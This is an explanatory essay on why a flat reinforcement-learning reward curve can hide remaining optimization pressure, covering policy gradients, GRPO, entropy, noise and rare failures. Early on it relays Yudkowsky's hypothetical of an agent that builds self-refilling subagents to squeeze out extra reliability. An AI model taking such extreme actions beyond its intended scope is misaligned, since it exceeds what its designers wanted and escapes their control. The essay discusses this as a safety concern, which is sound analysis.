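# Flat Training Reward and Remaining Optimization Pressure in Reinforcement Learning

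## What a flat reward curve measures and what optimization pressure is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that higher-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The system may be a program that plays Go, a controller for a robot arm, or a language model that answers mathematics questions. The people who run the training usually watch a reward curve, which plots the average score against training steps. A typical curve rises and then flattens. A flat curve sometimes means that training is finished, but a system can also change in many ways that leave its average score the same.

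Some vocabulary first. The trained system, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, is the *policy*. For a language model the action is a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of that response, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One sampled attempt at a task is a *rollout*, and a *reward* function $R(x,y)$ turns each rollout into a number. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the number comes from an automatic check, say 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback it usually comes from a second model that imitates human preferences. Training tries to raise the expected reward

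$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)],$$

an average over the training prompts and over every response the policy could give. Nobody can compute $J$ exactly for a language model, because there are far too many possible responses. The reward curve shows an estimate of it from the rollouts of each step.

A *reward plateau* is a stretch of training in which that average shows no visible trend. *Optimization pressure* is the tendency of further training updates to move the policy toward higher reward. Practitioners already know not to infer optimization pressure directly from a plateau. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to failed training runs, lists a flat solve rate with nonzero reward as a symptom to diagnose, and the first check is whether the policy can reach the task at all. A rising curve can also mislead. The same book mentions a reward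 that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Edge instantiation, and why a plateau might reassure

The distinction between a reward plateau and optimization pressure matters most to people who worry about what strong optimization does to an imperfectly specified goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky named one version of this worry in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry last edited in March 2016. The hypothesis is that, for most utility functions people might formalize or teach, the maximum lies at an edge of the solution space, at what looks to us like a "weird extreme".

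In the entry's example, someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, with about four buckets of water in mind. If the agent's utility grows with the amount of water, it floods the workplace. So the designer caps the utility, setting it to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. The agent then calculates that it can raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99% by building subagents that keep refilling it, in case one of them malfunctions. The agent still prefers this extreme plan because it raises expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9999.

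Extreme solutions are supposed to come from continued pushing toward higher scores, and that pushing can continue while the reward curve looks flat. A plateau therefore gives someone with this worry only limited reassurance, even if the behavior still looks ordinary. In Yudkowsky's cauldron story, the move from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in the subagents. That move would raise a reward curve by nine hundredths of a percentage point, which nobody would notice on a plot from 0 to 1. Yudkowsky also relays Stuart Russell's observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained aspects to extreme values, and a reward curve does not measure those unconstrained aspects.

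The analogy is limited because Yudkowsky's agent compares whole plans by expected utility and picks the best one, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts parameters a little at a time, based on rollouts the policy has sampled. A plan that never appears in a rollout earns no reward. So the cauldron example gives no reason to expect that a policy at 99.9% will go on to the edge, but it does show that a flat curve at 99.9% is weak evidence that it won't. Predicting whether it will requires looking at what an update responds to.

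### The update responds to differences in reward

The *policy gradient* is the direction in parameter space along which expected reward rises fastest. REINFORCE, the basic method for following it, uses the formula

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)\, s(x,y)], \qquad s(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The vector $s$ is the direction that makes the response $y$ more probable. It is called the *score function*, an unfortunate name because $s$ does not depend on the reward. The formula weights each rollout's direction by its reward and then averages over rollouts.

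Read quickly, this suggests that a policy which earns 1 on every rollout gets a strong push. It gets none, because the score function averages to zero. Probabilities sum to one, so $\mathbb{E}[s] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$. When one of two factors has mean zero, the average of their product is their covariance, and Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, accordingly write the gradient for a given prompt as

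$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathrm{Cov}\,\big(R(x,y),\; s(x,y)\big).$$

Adding a constant to every reward leaves a covariance alone. Only differences between the rewards of different responses count.

For example, suppose a policy chooses response A with probability $p$ and response B otherwise, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A. The gradient of expected reward is then $p(1-p)(R_A - R_B)$, where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the rewards for the two responses. At $p = 0.5$, the gradient is 0.25 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100, and it is zero if both responses earn 1 or both earn 0. Because the gradient also depends on $p(1-p)$, it is close to zero when the policy almost never tries the better response, even when the difference in reward is large.

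Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version. For any prompt, the norm of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward, raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the response length and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The average reward does not appear in the bound. If the policy always fails or always succeeds on a prompt, the reward does not vary and the expected gradient is zero. The gradient can also be small when the reward varies a lot, because the variation may be unrelated to any direction in which the parameters can move the policy.

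Practical algorithms build the dependence on differences into their arithmetic. They subtract a *baseline*, a typical reward for the prompt, and weight each rollout by its *advantage*, meaning how much better it scored than the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes the baseline from the policy's own attempts. In the form that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, set out, it samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt and gives response $i$ the advantage

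$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two of four responses are right and two are wrong, the group is mixed, and the right responses get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four earn the same reward, the group is tied, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal to that update.

Reward is rarely the only term in the training objective. Many recipes subtract a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Some add an *entropy bonus*. Entropy measures how varied the policy's choices are, and the bonus is meant to keep the policy from settling on a single answer too early. Yu and colleagues dropped the KL penalty, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to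 move far from its starting point anyway. They watched entropy closely instead, because in their early runs it fell fast and some groups filled with nearly identical responses.

### In the ideal case, a flat reward means a still policy

There is an idealized setting in which the reassuring inference is valid. Suppose that training follows the exact gradient of $J$ in infinitely small steps, so that $d\theta/dt = \nabla J$. Theorists call this gradient flow. By the chain rule,

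$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = \nabla J \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \|\nabla J\|^2 .$$

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) defines the rate of change of any quantity along the flow as the inner product of its gradient with $\nabla J$. The identity is the special case where the quantity is $J$ itself, which makes the rate of change $\|\nabla J\|^2$. This is never negative, so reward never falls along the flow. If $J$ stays exactly constant for a while, the gradient is zero throughout that time and the parameters don't move.

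Under gradient flow, three claims are therefore equivalent: the reward is flat, the reward gradient is zero, and the policy has stopped changing. People who are reassured by a plateau usually infer from the flat reward that the policy has stopped changing, without noticing that this inference depends on the identity.

Under gradient flow, the parameters can still move far when reward is nearly flat rather than exactly flat. If the gradient has constant length 0.001 and the flow runs for 10,000 units of time, reward rises by $0.001^2 \times 10{,}000 = 0.01$, which is too small to notice on most plots. Over the same time, the parameters travel a path of length $0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 10$. The difference arises because reward increases at a rate equal to the square of the gradient's length, while the parameters move at a speed equal to the length itself. How much behavior changes over that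 distance depends on the model.

A tiny gradient does not mean that the policy is near the best it could be, either. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a problem with a single prompt and a starting model that gives the optimal response a probability of at least one in six, then ran REINFORCE on it with exact gradients. Expected reward rises steadily in the first phase, but probability moves to good but suboptimal responses, and the probability of the optimal response becomes exponentially small. The gradient then nearly vanishes and a long plateau begins. The policy eventually reaches the optimum, but the number of steps this takes grows exponentially as the required accuracy tightens. During the plateau, reward is flat and the policy barely moves, even though further training would still improve it. *Exhausted pressure* therefore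 has to mean that further training, under stated conditions and over a stated horizon, would bring no meaningful reward-driven change, and a small current gradient is not enough to establish this.

### Assumptions that real training breaks

Real training estimates the gradient from finite samples. According to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), the REINFORCE estimate is right on average over batches, but any one batch can differ from the true gradient. The reward curve is also subject to sampling noise. Yu and colleagues used a large batch of 512 prompts per step with 16 responses each. Suppose half the answers are right. If all 8,192 rollouts were independent, the average reward would vary by about half a percentage point from step to step. If each prompt were either always solved or never solved, only which prompts were drawn would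 matter, and the average would vary by about two points. A policy that gained a hundredth of a point per step could therefore look flat for a couple of hundred steps. Noise also moves the policy, because the estimated gradient is seldom zero when rewards still vary within groups, even if the true gradient is zero.

The rollouts may not come from the policy being trained. Han and Hu point out that large systems generate text with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and that the two can assign different token probabilities from identical parameters. Engineers correct for the mismatch by reweighting, then truncate or clip the weights to keep them stable. The exact gradient depends only on differences in reward, but with clipped weights this property can fail. The weighted score function no longer averages to zero in general, so adding a constant to all rewards can change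 the update unless the algorithm centers either the rewards or the weighted scores.

Adam, an *adaptive optimizer*, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's typical gradient size. When gradients shrink, the divisor shrinks too, so the steps don't necessarily get smaller, and a growing share of each step may be rescaled noise. But Razin, Zhou and colleagues found in experiments with Adam that prompts with little reward variation still contributed a negligible amount compared with the others, because the rescaling applies to the whole batch.

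*Extra loss terms* separate the three claims most cleanly. Write the full objective as $J + K$, where $K$ collects the penalties and bonuses. Along the flow of the sum, reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = \|\nabla J\|^2 + \nabla J \cdot \nabla K ,$$

and this can be zero while $\nabla J$ is not. Return to responses A and B, with rewards 1 and 0, a reference model that picks each half the time, and a KL penalty with coefficient 0.5. The policy settles where the log-odds of A equal 2, at a probability of about 0.88. Reward is flat there and the policy is still, yet the reward gradient is about 0.105. The penalty is holding the policy against a live push, and if someone removed the penalty the policy would start to move again. Now let both responses earn 1 and replace the penalty with an entropy bonus. The reward gradient is zero everywhere and the reward never leaves 1, but a policy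 that starts at 90% A will drift steadily toward an even split.

The *task distribution* also changes, partly by design. Yu and colleagues discard prompts whose sampled responses are all right or all wrong and draw new ones until the batch is full. Every remaining prompt has at least one failed response, so the average reward over these prompts cannot reach its maximum, however good the policy becomes. Which prompts are useful also changes as the policy learns. In an experiment in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), 443 more prompts had become saturated by step 80, meaning the policy earned full reward on them.

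Whether training looks flat also depends on which average is plotted. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), the success rate on training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06% after the fifth pass through the data, while accuracy on validation problems stayed near 72%. A plot of validation accuracy alone would have shown a plateau while reward was still clearly changing the model. *Stable-Layers* (2026), which trains a model that splits images into layers, shows the reverse: reward climbed from about 0.70 to 0.83 in roughly 100 steps and then flattened, while measurements on held-out images kept improving. The paper correctly explains that GRPO needs differences within a group, not rising scores. It adds that the group's mean stays roughly constant because the candidates improve together, which is hard to follow, since the mean would rise if all their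 scores improved. Probably the gains were small compared with the variation in difficulty between images, or the held-out measurements captured something that barely affects the score.

Finally, a flat curve may come from *moving opponents*. In a game, $J$ depends on the opponent's parameters as well as the policy's, so its rate of change includes a term for the opponent's learning. If both sides improve at the same rate, the terms cancel and the curve stays flat even while both policies change quickly.

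### Where plateaus sit

The level at which a reward curve flattens narrows the possible explanations. When it flattens at the *ceiling*, nearly every rollout earns the maximum reward. Yu and colleagues found that the share of prompts whose sampled answers were all correct kept growing during training, so fewer prompts produced any gradient. The remaining reward signal comes from occasional failures.

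At the *floor*, nearly every rollout fails, and the covariance is close to zero for the same reason. The policy therefore gets almost no learning signal, even though it has everything left to learn. Razin, Zhou and colleagues found that three of the seven datasets in a text-generation benchmark contained a considerable number of inputs with poor average reward and almost no variation in reward. A short round of supervised training on example answers helped. On some datasets, using examples for only 1% of the inputs let later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached when examples for all the inputs were used. A plateau at the floor can therefore be due more to the starting policy than to the task.

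Plateaus in between are the hardest to interpret. Schaul and colleagues studied a toy problem with two situations and two actions, where the policy earns 1 for matching the action to the situation. The situations share one parameter, so progress on one tends to set back the other. In many runs, the policy masters one situation first, and total reward then stays near half its maximum. When the success probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, reward grows more than 600 times more slowly than when both are 0.5. Reward later climbs faster again as the policy learns the neglected situation. Their formal definition of a plateau requires this later rise, because it defines a plateau as an inflection point where a flattening curve starts to steepen. The definition works for analysis, but it doesn't help someone in the middle of a run, who cannot yet know whether the curve will steepen.

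Gaps in difficulty within the training data can produce the same shape. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained models on mixtures of multiplication problems with different numbers of digits. When the mixture covered a smooth range of difficulties, the models progressed steadily from easy problems to hard ones. With large jumps between difficulties, performance on the longer problems either stayed flat for long periods before rising sharply or never improved.

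An intermediate plateau can also come from the reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes gradient flow with a KL penalty and proves that the time needed for a given gain in reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the lower bound tenfold. A reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can still cause a plateau if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy produces. The same reward model may separate another policy's responses well, so flatness depends on both the reward and the policy.

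A policy that plays a symmetric zero-sum game against an exact copy of itself scores half the points on average at any skill level, so its reward curve stays flat throughout training.

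## Plateaus caused by noise, exhausted data and lost exploration

Training reward can look flat while progress continues. It can also be flat because progress has stopped, even though a modest change to the training setup would restart it.

### Gains too small to see

Take a policy that succeeds on 90% of its rollouts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward of a single rollout then has a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. To check for improvement, we could compare the average over $n$ earlier rollouts with the average over $n$ later ones. If all the rollouts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

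$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.09}{n}}.$$

For a true gain of 0.2 percentage points, or 0.002, to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.001, which requires $n = 180{,}000$ rollouts on each side. At 1,024 rollouts per batch, that is about 176 batches before and 176 after. A policy improving at this pace gains more than a percentage point every thousand steps, but any stretch of a hundred steps would look flat.

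Even this calculation understates the number of rollouts needed. A true gain of exactly two standard errors passes a two-standard-error test only about half the time, and passing it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many rollouts. Rollouts also aren't independent, since attempts at the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case described earlier, where only the draw of prompts matters, a batch of 64 prompts with 16 attempts each provides only as much information as 64 independent rollouts, so the number of batches needed rises from 176 to about 2,800. Scoring both versions of the policy on the same fixed prompts helps a lot because it removes the noise from drawing different prompts.

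A model's score can vary between runs on the same problems because its attempts are sampled randomly. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran one frozen model ten times on about 1,000 hard mathematics problems, with 128 attempts per problem in each run. The share of problems solved at least once averaged 19.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.43 percentage points between runs. With that much noise, two checkpoints measured once each would have to differ by about four points for the difference to exceed two standard errors.

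Averaging over prompts can hide larger changes. If success climbs from 80% to 90% on half the prompts and falls from 90% to 80% on the other half, the average stays at 85% while the policy changes on every prompt. Exact gradient flow rules this out, but real updates use batches of only some prompts, and improving success on those can lower success on the rest. Plotting each prompt separately helps little, because with 16 attempts per prompt, an 85% success rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Grouping prompts by topic or difficulty and plotting each group is more practical, though gains and losses can still cancel within a group.

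### Lost exploration

Reward can also stop rising because the policy has stopped exploring. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) shows that for a softmax policy, which turns raw scores into probabilities as language models do, the norm of the reward gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. The gradient is therefore small when entropy is very low, though high entropy doesn't guarantee a large gradient. In the earlier two-response example, the gradient drops to about 0.01 if the policy picks the better response once in a hundred tries.

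Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made entropy central to discussions of plateaus with *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems, using neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. Entropy dropped steeply at the start and kept falling toward zero, while validation accuracy rose quickly and then leveled off. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, an average of 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, these figures had reached 94% and 93%.

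The data from these runs fit a simple curve,

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is validation accuracy, $H$ is the average entropy per token, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and dataset. Accuracy rises as entropy falls and reaches $b - a$ when entropy hits zero. At entropy $H$ the remaining gain is $a(e^{H} - 1)$, or roughly $aH$ when $H$ is small. If the curve continues to hold, a policy with almost no entropy left has almost nothing left to gain. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Cui and colleagues concluded that the policy trades entropy for performance and that the ceiling is predictable.

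They also worked out why entropy falls. Raising the probability of an already likely response makes the policy more concentrated, while raising the probability of a rare one spreads it out. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each action, one update changes entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi,\; \pi A\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi$ the probability of an action and $A$ its advantage. The covariance stayed mostly positive in their training, so the responses that scored well were largely ones the policy already favored. Entropy loss was then a by-product of successful learning. That makes the fitted curve hard to interpret, because accuracy and entropy would move together whether or not low entropy causes the plateau.

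Cui and colleagues' own attempts to control entropy suggest that the curve is not a fixed limit. An entropy bonus with coefficient 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not beat the other methods they tried, while smaller coefficients barely affected entropy and 0.01 made it explode. KL-Cov, which penalizes changes only on the tokens with the highest covariance (at most one in 500), worked better. It kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did once GRPO's entropy had leveled off, and it raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. These models scored higher than GRPO while keeping more entropy, the reverse of what the curve would suggest. Cui and colleagues say that the relation may not be universal, and that they saw no relationship between the entropy they imposed and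 the resulting performance.

### Is low entropy the cause?

Later work mostly supports that caution. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some studies attribute early convergence to falling entropy while another improved performance by minimizing entropy, and questions whether there is a direct causal link.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy dipped, then recovered and fluctuated around that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and passed that of a run without the bonus, which had plateaued early. Accuracy can therefore improve without a lasting loss of entropy. They also measured the correlation between entropy and accuracy during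 training, which was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, +0.63 on an instruction-following one, and between −0.15 and +0.15 on four of the five mathematics benchmarks. If the curve of Cui and colleagues applied everywhere, all of these correlations would be strongly negative.

Entropy is a poor guide partly because it adds up several kinds of variety. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of a complete response $Y$ by whether it earned the reward:

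$$H(Y) = H(R) + p\,H(Y \mid R{=}1) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid R{=}0),$$

where $p$ is the success rate on the prompt. Imagine a policy that gives the same correct solution half the time and spreads the other half evenly over four wrong answers. Its entropy is $1 + \tfrac12 \times 2 = 2$ bits. A second policy is always correct and spreads its probability evenly over four different solutions, which also gives 2 bits. If training makes each policy settle on one correct solution, entropy falls from 2 bits to zero in both cases. The first policy has learned to avoid errors. The second has lost three ways of solving the problem and gained no reward, and the loss may matter on new problems.

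The same study compared six training objectives at two model sizes, and accuracy did not follow entropy. One objective drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it ended with 71% accuracy on a standard mathematics test. Each combination of objective and model size had only one seed, so small differences in accuracy are weak evidence that one objective is better than another.

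Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test causation more directly in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 500 steps with ordinary GRPO, with entropy added to the loss, or with entropy added to the reward. All three runs then continued with ordinary GRPO for another 500 steps. Both additions raised entropy while they lasted. Once they ended, the runs drifted back to the baseline and reached no higher plateau. This is decent evidence against the idea that adding entropy early improves the final result, but it offers little evidence about adding entropy after the plateau has started.

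Jia and colleagues also caution against plots that average many runs, such as their own 12-run average and the 11-run average of Cui and colleagues. Individual runs can have quite different entropy curves, but averaging smooths them into a single pattern in which entropy drops and accuracy levels off.

Their own remedy changes the advantages and does not directly control entropy. Each prompt gets a fixed total reward, split among its correct rollouts, so each of $k$ correct rollouts receives an amount proportional to $1/k$. A prompt that the policy usually solves then has less influence on the update than one it rarely solves. The change raised scores by up to 12.5 points on one competition set and up to 10 on two others, often with lower entropy than before. Those are the best cases, on small test sets (a year of AIME has 30 problems, so 10 points is three of them). Still, in these cases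 performance rose above the plateau when only the advantage rule changed.

### Rolling back and resuming

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that answers questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per attempt. Late in training, entropy fell sharply while reward and validation accuracy stopped improving. They went back to the checkpoint from step 20, raised the entropy coefficient to 0.005, cut the learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$, and continued training to step 25. Entropy eventually recovered, reward began to rise again, and validation accuracy ended higher than in the original run.

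The comparison controls for differences in earlier training, because both continuations started from the same policy and the resumed one also restored the optimizer's state. But Tai and colleagues changed the entropy coefficient and the learning rate together, so either could be responsible for the result. The learning rate can affect a plateau by itself, for instance when a schedule lowers it until updates barely change the policy. They also report no repeat runs, and another continuation from step 20 with the old settings might have done better than the original because it sampled different rollouts.

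The resumed phase was also short. It covered only 160 prompts (five steps of 32), so random sampling alone could give the average reward a standard error of up to four points. The validation score at step 25 was 42.3% with a limit of 75 tool rounds, while the reported benchmark score was 35.7% with a limit of 50. Comparing the validation score with one measured under a lower limit would therefore overstate the recovery.

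I would not put much weight on the entropy explanation here, but the run is reasonable evidence that the original continuation had not reached this policy's best possible performance.

 It is also compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues, whose boost came early and ended long before the final plateau.

### New problems for a saturated policy

Training data can also run out as more prompts in a fixed dataset become saturated. The number of problems is a poor guide to when this happens. Jin and colleagues found that a model trained on about 600 problems performed comparably to one trained on about 17,000.

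In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on new problems could improve a policy that had stopped improving. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that another group had trained for over 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, until its performance saturated on a dataset of about 136,000 problems. They then trained it on 400 environments, which are programs that generate problems and check the answers. In one environment, the model has to sort a list. When accuracy at an environment's hardest current level reaches 90%, the program adds a harder level, such as longer lists.

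| Training from the saturated checkpoint | H100 GPU hours | Average gain on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Continued on the original data | 3,600 | 0.49 points |
| Adaptive environments | about 1,100 | 3.37 points |

The adaptive environments brought more than twenty times as much improvement per GPU hour. The gains are in benchmark accuracy, not training reward. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because the group behind the original model supplied the continued checkpoint and the two continuations may also differ in their training settings.

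A separate experiment by Zeng and colleagues isolates the effect of adapting problem difficulty. In a single environment with only very easy problems, the share of prompts with differing rewards eventually fell to zero and learning stalled. A wide fixed range of difficulties preserved some learning signal, but many problems were too easy or too hard to be useful. Across 256 environments and four starting models, adaptive difficulty consistently beat a fixed range on held-out environments, even though the fixed range covered every level the adaptive runs reached.

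Adaptive difficulty can also flatten the reward curve. Each time the policy gets good at the hardest level, harder problems are added and its accuracy falls. Reward can then stay roughly constant while the policy solves steadily harder problems.

### Plateaus that depend on the settings

Some plateaus persist through much longer training. Labiad and colleagues trained a small model to suggest ideas to a larger, frozen one that solved the problems. They extended two runs from 200 steps to 750 and 900. After the first few hundred steps, the share of held-out problems solved within 128 attempts fluctuated around 38–40%. One run later collapsed to about 28%, and its entropy *rose* sharply around the same time, as more of the small model's suggestions hit the length limit. The noise could hide a slow gain of a point, but a few hundred more steps clearly brought no large improvement. Only the length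 of training changed, so the experiment doesn't show what effect other data or another reward would have had.

Jia and colleagues distinguish natural convergence from premature convergence, in which the algorithm causes training to stall although another algorithm could reach a better solution. In one experiment, they kept the model, problems and answer checker fixed and varied the gap between high and low rewards and the strength of the KL penalty. The ratio of the reward gap to the KL coefficient was 5,000, 2,000 or 200 across the three runs. Runs with a larger ratio plateaued earlier. Runs with a smaller ratio plateaued later but learned more slowly and finished with lower accuracy, so delaying a plateau is not an improvement in itself. The timing and height of a plateau below the maximum reward therefore depend on the policy, data and optimizer settings as well as the task.

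## Rare failures as a remaining source of reward signal

A policy that succeeds on 99% of its rollouts still gets a reward signal from the 1% that fail. This signal fades only slowly as failures get rarer, and several standard parts of training amplify it.

### A logit that keeps climbing

Take again the two-response policy, with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, and call the log-odds of A $z$. (Machine learning people call such a raw score, before its conversion into a probability, a *logit*.) With $p$ as the probability of A, gradient flow gives

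$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p) = \frac{1}{e^{z} + 2 + e^{-z}}.$$

Moving the denominator to the left and integrating from an even split, with $z = 0$ at $t = 0$, gives

$$e^{z} - e^{-z} + 2z = t.$$

Once $z$ reaches a few units, the term $e^z$ is much larger than the other two, so $z \approx \ln t$ and the failure rate $1-p$ is approximately $1/t$.

The reward rises from about 0.99 at $t = 100$ to about 0.9999 at $t = 10{,}000$, which looks flat on a plot from 0 to 1. Over the same period, the log-odds rise from 4.6 to 9.2 under the approximation (4.5 to 9.2 in the exact solution), so the parameter moves about as far during this plateau as it did while the reward climbed from 0.5 to 0.99.

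Each extra nine of reliability takes ten times as long as the one before. The agent in Yudkowsky's cauldron story goes from 99.9% to 99.99%, which here takes from about $t = 1{,}000$ to $t = 10{,}000$, nine times as long as all the training before it. The pressure to eliminate the last fraction of a percent of failures never quite stops, but with plain gradient steps, a run may well end before that pressure has had much effect.

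The $1/t$ law also holds with more than two choices. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) studied policies with a separate logit for each of $K$ actions, trained with exact gradients. They proved that a policy that starts from equal probabilities, with a learning rate of 0.4, falls short of the best expected reward by at most $5K^2/t$ after $t$ steps. They also proved that the shortfall is eventually at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the best action and the runner-up, so this method cannot beat $1/t$ in the long run. For two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, the bounds are $20/t$ and about $0.17/t$, and the two-choice calculation, adjusted for their setup, gives $1.25/t$.

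The constant in front of $1/t$ can be large if training starts badly. In an example from Mei and colleagues, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A run that started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% came close to the optimum within 100 steps. Another that started with 1%, 5% and 94% drifted toward the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 steps to get away from it.

In the two-choice example, the policy's log-odds keep rising unless an entropy bonus or a similar penalty stops them. An entropy bonus with coefficient $\tau$ makes them settle at $1/\tau$, and Mei and colleagues proved that policies trained with such a bonus converge exponentially fast. With $\tau = 0.2$, the log-odds settle at 5 and the policy still fails about 0.7% of the time.

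### One failure among eight rollouts

In practice, training uses only a few sampled rollouts per prompt. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt, and seven are correct. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8 \approx 0.33$. The failure gets an advantage of $-0.875/0.33 \approx -2.65$, and each success gets $0.125/0.33 \approx +0.38$, so the one failure has as much weight as the seven successes combined. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the general pattern that GRPO penalizes a failure more heavily than it reinforces a success when the policy succeeds more than half the time.

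Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how hard such a group pushes. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct and the group is mixed, the update from that prompt is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average score functions of the correct and incorrect responses. The difference between them gives the direction, away from the failures and toward the successes. The reward's standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the strength. An evenly split group of eight has $\sigma = 0.5$, so a group with one failure still pushes at two thirds of the maximum strength.

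A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, which changes the strength from $\sigma$ to $\sigma^2$. For one failure in eight, this lowers the strength from 0.33 to 0.11. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise puts the reduction in strength at nearly a factor of 3 for groups of eight, and up to a factor of 10 for groups of 64 to 128.

With very large groups, the division changes the convergence law itself. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reduces GRPO to two classes of response and derives an equation for the failure rate $q$:

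$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -\eta\,[q(1-q)]^2\,(f_{\text{good}} - f_{\text{bad}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $f$ is the average advantage of each class. In a large group the gap between the two averages is $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which grows as failures get rarer. Putting that in and solving for small $q$ with $\eta = 1$ gives a failure rate of about $4/t^2$ instead of $1/t$. At $t = 100$, the two-choice policy would fail once in 2,500 tries instead of once in about 90.

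Drawing on earlier work, Bay and Yearick explain that with large groups, GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rather than the success rate $p$ itself. At 99% success, 1% of the possible reward is left to gain, but 6.4% of the range of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ remains.

Groups of eight get only part of that boost because, when failures are rare, most groups contain none, and no normalization can produce a reward signal from those groups. If the failure rate $q is small, about $8q$ of the groups contain one failure, and each of those pushes on the logit with strength 0.33, so the average push is about $2.65q$. Without the division it would be $0.875q$. Both are proportional to the failure rate, so the $1/t$ law returns, and GRPO is about three times faster than Dr. GRPO.

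The share of mixed groups falls steeply as the success rate $p$ approaches 1. A group of eight is tied with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, so about 57% of groups are mixed at a success rate of 0.9, 7.7% at 0.99 and 0.8% at 0.999. These figures assume the same success rate on every prompt, and for a given average they are upper limits. A policy that always solves 99% of the prompts and never solves the rest also averages 0.99, but none of its groups are mixed and the reward gradient is zero. The average reward is therefore not enough to determine how much signal is left. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) defines a more direct measure, the fraction of prompts whose sampled rewards vary, which can be logged from rewards that training already collects.

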